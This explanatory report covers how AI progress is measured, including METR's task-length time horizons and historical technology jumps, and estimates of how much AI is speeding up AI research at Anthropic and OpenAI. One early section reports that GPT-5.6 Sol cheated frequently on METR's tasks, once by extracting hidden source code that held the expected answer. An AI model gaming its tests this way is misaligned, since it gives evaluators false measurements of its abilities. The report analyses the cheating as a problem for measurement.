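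METR's main measure is the length of task a model can complete, rather than a percentage score. METR first times people with the relevant skills on each task, most of which involve software. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to the model's success rate. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. The horizon does not measure how long the model can run, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. A model might take 20 minutes to finish a task that takes a person ten hours.

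A simple version of the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80 per cent of three-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 48-hour tasks. METR also reads an 80 per cent horizon off the same curve, which is three hours in this example. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the 80 per cent figure as more useful for deciding which tasks to give a model when nobody will check the results.

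This measure can cover a wide range of ability. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR combined three sets of tasks. The shortest tasks are software steps that take a person a second, and the longest are research problems that take an expert eight hours. This range let METR put GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent paragraph, on the same graph as models that write complex programs.

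The longest time horizons are now difficult to measure. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model's horizon depends only on those 31 tasks, each takes a person exactly eight hours, and b is 1.

| Tasks completed out of 31 | 50 per cent horizon |
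|---|---|
| 18 | 11 hours |
| 25 | 33 hours |
| 28 | 75 hours |
| 30 | 240 hours |
| 31 | Infinite |

Two more successes raise the model's horizon from 75 hours to 240, and a third makes it infinite. METR's real curve is less fragile because it uses tasks of many lengths, but it is sensitive for the same reason. When a model completes most of the longest tasks available, METR has to use a handful of failures to estimate how it would do on tasks it hasn't been given.

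METR (2026) ran into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated often, and more than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
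|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting cheats as failures assumes that the model couldn't have completed the tasks honestly, which may be false. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

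The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule can shift the result by about a year and a half of progress. Under the most generous rule, Sol would look like the start of an extraordinary rise in capability. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that Sol would be about level with Claude Opus 4.6 under METR's usual rule. The ECI, however, puts Sol six points ahead.

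METR concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, based on its other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. That was sensible given the unclear result, but evaluators who use the trend to interpret unclear results will find it harder to notice when a model departs from it.

### How often technologies jump

Past technologies offer a rough guide to how often such departures happen. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reported a search for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends. The group measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if the longest ship gets a metre longer every year and then someone builds one 150 metres longer, the jump is worth about 150 years. The group looked for jumps of at least ten years and classed those of more than a hundred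 years as large.

The group found ten events that clearly caused a large jump on at least one measure, and 53 that caused smaller or less certain jumps. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, which released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive, and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship much bigger than any before it. Most improvements in these technologies did not cause a large jump.

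These figures don't translate directly into a probability for AI, because the sample wasn't random. The group looked for trends that might contain a jump, and about a third of them had a large one. The share for technology in general is presumably lower. The result also depends on which measures people choose. A ship can be a huge outlier in size without changing the cost of moving goods much, and a project that checks enough measures will eventually find a jump in one of them.

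Trends are also hard to extrapolate when a benchmark has a short history. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from 0.50 to 1.5 per cent in roughly the two months before Opus 5's predecessor, Opus 4.8, set its record. If that trend was a straight line, reaching Opus 5's 30.16 per cent should have taken almost five more years. If the score was tripling every two months, it should have taken five and a half months. The actual rise took about two months and happened in at least two steps, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 7.8 per cent in between. Two early points are too few to show which curve to use, and both estimates fall short of the ten-year threshold.

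Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them very hard to find in a fast-moving field. On the ECI, ten years of progress at the current rate is 140 points. Astra is about 41 points above GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. If a company released a model tomorrow that was as far ahead of Astra as Astra is of GPT-4, people would have very little time to adjust, but the jump would equal only about three years of progress and would not count as a discontinuity.

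## Measuring whether AI is speeding up its own development

Benchmark scores measure how good AI models are, but a takeoff depends on whether each gain makes the next one come faster. A company that hired more researchers every year could build steadily better models without a takeoff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from the paper's code and data. Models went from succeeding about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later. Anthropic noted that public benchmarks like this can't measure how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that doing so takes evidence from inside the companies.

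People often confuse the share of research that AI does, how much faster research goes as a result, and whether this speed-up keeps growing. Suppose a company's models normally gain 14 points a year on a capability index. AI then takes over half the research, and progress doubles to 28 points a year. If the speed-up stays at 2x, the models gain 84 points in three years. If it grows from 2x to 3x to 4.5x because each year's models are better researchers, they gain 133. Only a speed-up that keeps growing in this way could become a takeoff, but in the first year the models gain 28 points in both cases.

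### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

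Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August. By August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none had reached AL5, where an AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution by itself.

The word "leads" can suggest more independence than Claude has. If a researcher tells Claude to find out why a training run keeps slowing down, and Claude investigates and writes a fix, Claude has led the task, even though the researcher chose the problem and is still responsible for checking the answer.

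Anthropic produced the figures by examining Slack messages and other internal records and using its own models to rate the work. There were too many records for people to read, but using models as raters makes comparisons over time less reliable, because a newer model might rate the same task more generously. Staff may also mention Claude more often now that everyone uses it. Anthropic could test for such errors by having people rate a sample of tasks without knowing which month they came from. These errors are unlikely to explain most of the rise from under 1 to 26 per cent, but they could easily account for a change of a few percentage points from one month to the next.

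Like Yudkowsky's improvements counter of 2001, the index measures the amount of activity but not its importance. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, but that count doesn't show whether they were doing the most important quarter of the research or the most tedious.

### What 26 per cent could do to the speed

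Suppose a project consists of 100 days of work, and each task has to wait for the one before it. If AI did 26 days' worth of tasks in no time at all, the other 74 days would remain, so the project would run 100/74, or 1.35, times as fast. In general, if AI does a share s of the work instantly, the greatest possible speed-up is:

1 / (1 − s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work AI does instantly | Greatest speed-up |
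|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 |
| 26% | 1.35 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

The limit rises slowly at first and then steeply. If the share rose by another 26 percentage points every six months, the limit would go from 1.35 to 2.1 and then to 4.5, so a steady rise in automation could make the speed-up grow faster and faster.

In practice, the work Claude leads takes time. If Claude needs five days for its 26 days' worth of tasks and people need another five to check the results, the project takes 84 days and the speed-up is only 1.19. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

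The 1.35 limit holds only for a fixed amount of work done one task at a time, with no help from AI on the other 74 per cent. Anthropic's research meets none of these conditions. Claude collaborates on roughly another 64 per cent of the work. If that part went twice as fast, and the 26 per cent still took no time, the 100 days would shrink to 42, a speed-up of 2.4.

The limit also fails when people work in parallel. Suppose 40 of the 100 days form a chain of tasks that determines when the project finishes, while colleagues do the other 60 days of work. If all of Claude's 26 days are in that chain, the project could finish in 14 days instead of 40, nearly three times as fast, but if none of them are, it will finish no sooner.

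Finally, the amount of work can grow. When experiments take less effort, researchers run many that they would otherwise have skipped. These extra experiments could make up a quarter of all the work without speeding up the original projects, or one of them could lead to a discovery that saves a year. So nobody can convert the share of work that Claude leads into a speed-up without knowing which tasks it leads and what would have happened to them without Claude.

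### From 3 times to 52 times as fast

One of Anthropic's own results looks far more dramatic. Anthropic reported that on a task in which Claude has to make AI training code run faster, the speed-up its models achieved rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in under a year. A job that originally took 52 hours would take about 17 hours with the earlier model's code and about one hour with the later model's.

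This is real, useful AI research. But suppose that running such code takes up a fifth of a research project's time. The older model's 3-fold speed-up would make the whole project 1.15 times as fast, and the newer model's 52-fold speed-up would make it 1.24 times as fast. The project would therefore go about 8 per cent faster with the newer model than with the older one, although the newer model's code runs 17 times faster.

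Success on this task also may not carry over to other tasks. Timing a program shows whether it runs faster, so an AI agent can try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that work. Testing a new model design takes much longer because someone has to train the model. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and note the common view that agents take only the low-hanging fruit. Such an agent might make many improvements quickly and then stall while many others remain to be found.

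Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give two reasons why gains from using AI to improve AI may produce only a temporary "growth spurt". First, some parts of a system are close to a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Second, if AI improves one part of the training process but not another, the unimproved part soon accounts for nearly all the cost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 paper on ways AI might cause a catastrophe, also cautions that improving one component need not improve a system's general research ability.

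Anthropic tested broader skills by comparing its models with human researchers on decisions that come up in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for 2025 models. Making these decisions is closer to research judgement than making code run faster, but the models didn't have to decide which questions were worth asking.

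### How strong the loop has to be

The term recursive self-improvement doesn't help much here because people use it differently. As METR (2026) pointed out in a research note, some use it for any feedback from AI models to AI progress, and others only for feedback that is fully automated or strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom wrote that note, instead look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute (the computing power used to train models).

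Full automation isn't enough to meet this definition. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even Good's machine-designing machines might not cause an explosion, because the difficulty of finding improvements could grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

The loop in their model has three links. Better models contribute more to research, more research produces better algorithms, and better algorithms produce better models. The strength of each link is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Acceleration sustains itself if:

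return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

(This is the same condition as a growth exponent p above 1, applied to the efficiency of the algorithms.)

One way to estimate the return to research is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year, so the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds annually. Staff numbers and the compute available for experiments have also roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of ln(3)/ln(3), or 1. With a return of 1, if algorithms become 15 per cent more efficient, research effort has to grow by about 15 per cent to keep improving them at the same rate.

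The estimate of how algorithms affect capability uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models have gained about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, or about 4.5 points for each doubling. The estimate assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute.

There is almost no direct evidence on the remaining figure, the effect of capability on research effort, but the other two determine how large it must be for the loop to sustain itself. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each additional ECI point must raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. That extra effort would make algorithms about 15 per cent better, which would add another point.

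They then estimate how much each point has actually raised productivity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey for the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At that rate the loop's strength is about 0.56, a little over half the threshold. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research about 12 times as productive.

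Cunningham and colleagues think the 9 per cent is probably too high, because staff may overestimate their gains and research depends on more than labour. But they also expect each point to have a growing effect, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points would not show this growth. If the first eight points had made staff only 5 per cent more productive and the last eight had made them 3.8 times as productive, the total would still be about fourfold, but each of the last eight points would have been worth about 18 per cent, which is above the threshold.

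The result is also very sensitive to the other figures. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year once everything after initial training is included. They also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so total research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

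| Assumption | Return to research | Gain in effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Both triple every year | 1 | 15% |
| Algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year | 2.1 | 7% |
| Research effort rises fivefold a year | 0.7 | 23% |

With the tenfold estimate, a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough. In the METR note, the two authors called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The equation is useful mainly for identifying what companies would need to measure. The conclusion that the loop is still too weak depends on a staff survey and a few rough growth rates.

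### Has progress sped up?

Researchers can also look for an acceleration in the results. In July 2025, CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on the subject. Its report, *When AI Builds AI*, contrasts observers who thought fully automated AI research was on its way with others who saw only a mundane extension of existing software tools. By September 2026, hardly anyone doubted that AI was contributing to research, but people still disagreed about its effect.

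In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that progress had become drastically faster because AI was building AI. The finding in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published the same month, was more cautious: there was no sustained doubling of the rate of progress that was attributable to AI. According to thezvi, the card's estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. These statements are compatible, because eighteen months of progress in a year is drastically faster but less than double the earlier pace. The writer Ramez Naam disagreed with Amodei. He accepted that AI had reached a higher level but didn't see the rate of improvement rising.

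METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, is the best outside evidence so far. Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though it stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is well above the 1.35 limit for automating a quarter of a fixed workload, but the gap is less surprising given that staff told METR that most of the progress came from people working with AI assistance. CNA's *Anthropic's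 models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* also reported METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that the rate hadn't risen, but it doesn't show that the rate will keep rising. Within weeks, the estimates from Anthropic and METR rose from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card to 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card, and then to 1.9 on METR's benchmark measure. The 1.7 and 1.9 are mostly estimates of the same average with different models in it, rather than speeds at two different times. According to Infobae, METR explained that its figure was higher than the Haiku card's because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. If adding the newest models raises the average, progress may well have been fastest at the end, but a few models are not enough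 to tell a growing speed-up from one that has already levelled off.

Ajeya Cotra noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on how soon something else limits progress. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about them several times during its assessment and wasn't confident in this conclusion. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

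### Other reasons for faster progress

More computing power is the most obvious alternative explanation. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the leading companies' staff numbers have grown two- to threefold a year. Steady growth was already part of the old trend, so it can't explain why progress became faster, but a sudden increase in the growth rate could. METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster. That doesn't rule out faster growth in the compute that companies use for experiments, which is much larger. In 2024, about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute went on final training runs.

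A speed-up may also come from a human discovery. The speed-up that Epoch AI found in 2024 coincided with the first reasoning models, which could raise scores without a feedback loop. Another discovery of that size in late 2025 would look much the same on a graph. To rule it out, METR would have to know which advances produced the recent gains and who or what came up with them. Anthropic considers this information confidential.

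Much of the remaining evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported gains of about 4 times with Mythos Preview. In informal Slack polls in October, they reported gains of about 12 times with the newest internal model. The Indian Express noted that the October figure was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

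METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. The company-wide figures support this judgment: if staff really were 12 times as productive, most of the benefit was lost before it reached the models, which were improving only about twice as fast. The polls are therefore a weak basis for applying the equation from Cunningham and colleagues. A doubling of research effort meets their threshold if it takes fewer than about 4.5 ECI points, so the poll numbers would imply that the loop already sustains itself if the internal model is less than 4.5 points ahead of Mythos 5.

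METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing. People can even be wrong about whether AI helps. In an influential 2025 study, experienced programmers took longer when they used AI but believed it had sped them up.

Spending on AI is harder to exaggerate than an opinion of how useful it is. Willison (2026) reproduced a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's use of AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. A company that manages its budget sensibly wouldn't pay that much unless it expected at least as much in return. But the chart only shows what OpenAI expects, and companies sometimes overspend on promising technology.

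A different weakness of the METR assessment is that outsiders can't check it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic invited METR in, had the right to remove confidential information, and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, and promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis.

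A company could get better evidence by randomly assigning some research teams the newest model and others last year's, then comparing their progress over three months. This would directly measure the effect of capability on research effort, which is the number missing from the equation, but half the teams would have to work with worse tools. A less disruptive option that Cunningham and colleagues suggest is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. This again relies on opinion, but it would help show whether a shortage of compute is about to limit the gains from AI.

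### Where companies draw the line

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how its safety measures should change as its models improve, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra explains, the July 2026 version sets two conditions for reaching this threshold. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, the increase must plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

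Both conditions can be interpreted in more than one way. On the public ECI, a company improving at 20 points a year has more than doubled the rate from before April 2024 (about 8 points) but is well short of doubling the rate since then (about 15). If Anthropic's rate doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to only 1.8 times the old one. Anthropic would then have reached the threshold only if "plausibly attributable" does not require AI to account for the whole doubling.

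METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra concluded from the review that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

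OpenAI set a higher threshold for its most serious level of AI self-improvement in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. One way for a model to reach it was to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

Requiring the speed-up to last is sensible, because a brief burst could come from a single lucky discovery. But this requirement also delays detection. If a company waits six months to confirm that its rate of progress has doubled, it will have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in a year, and more if the speed-up is still growing.
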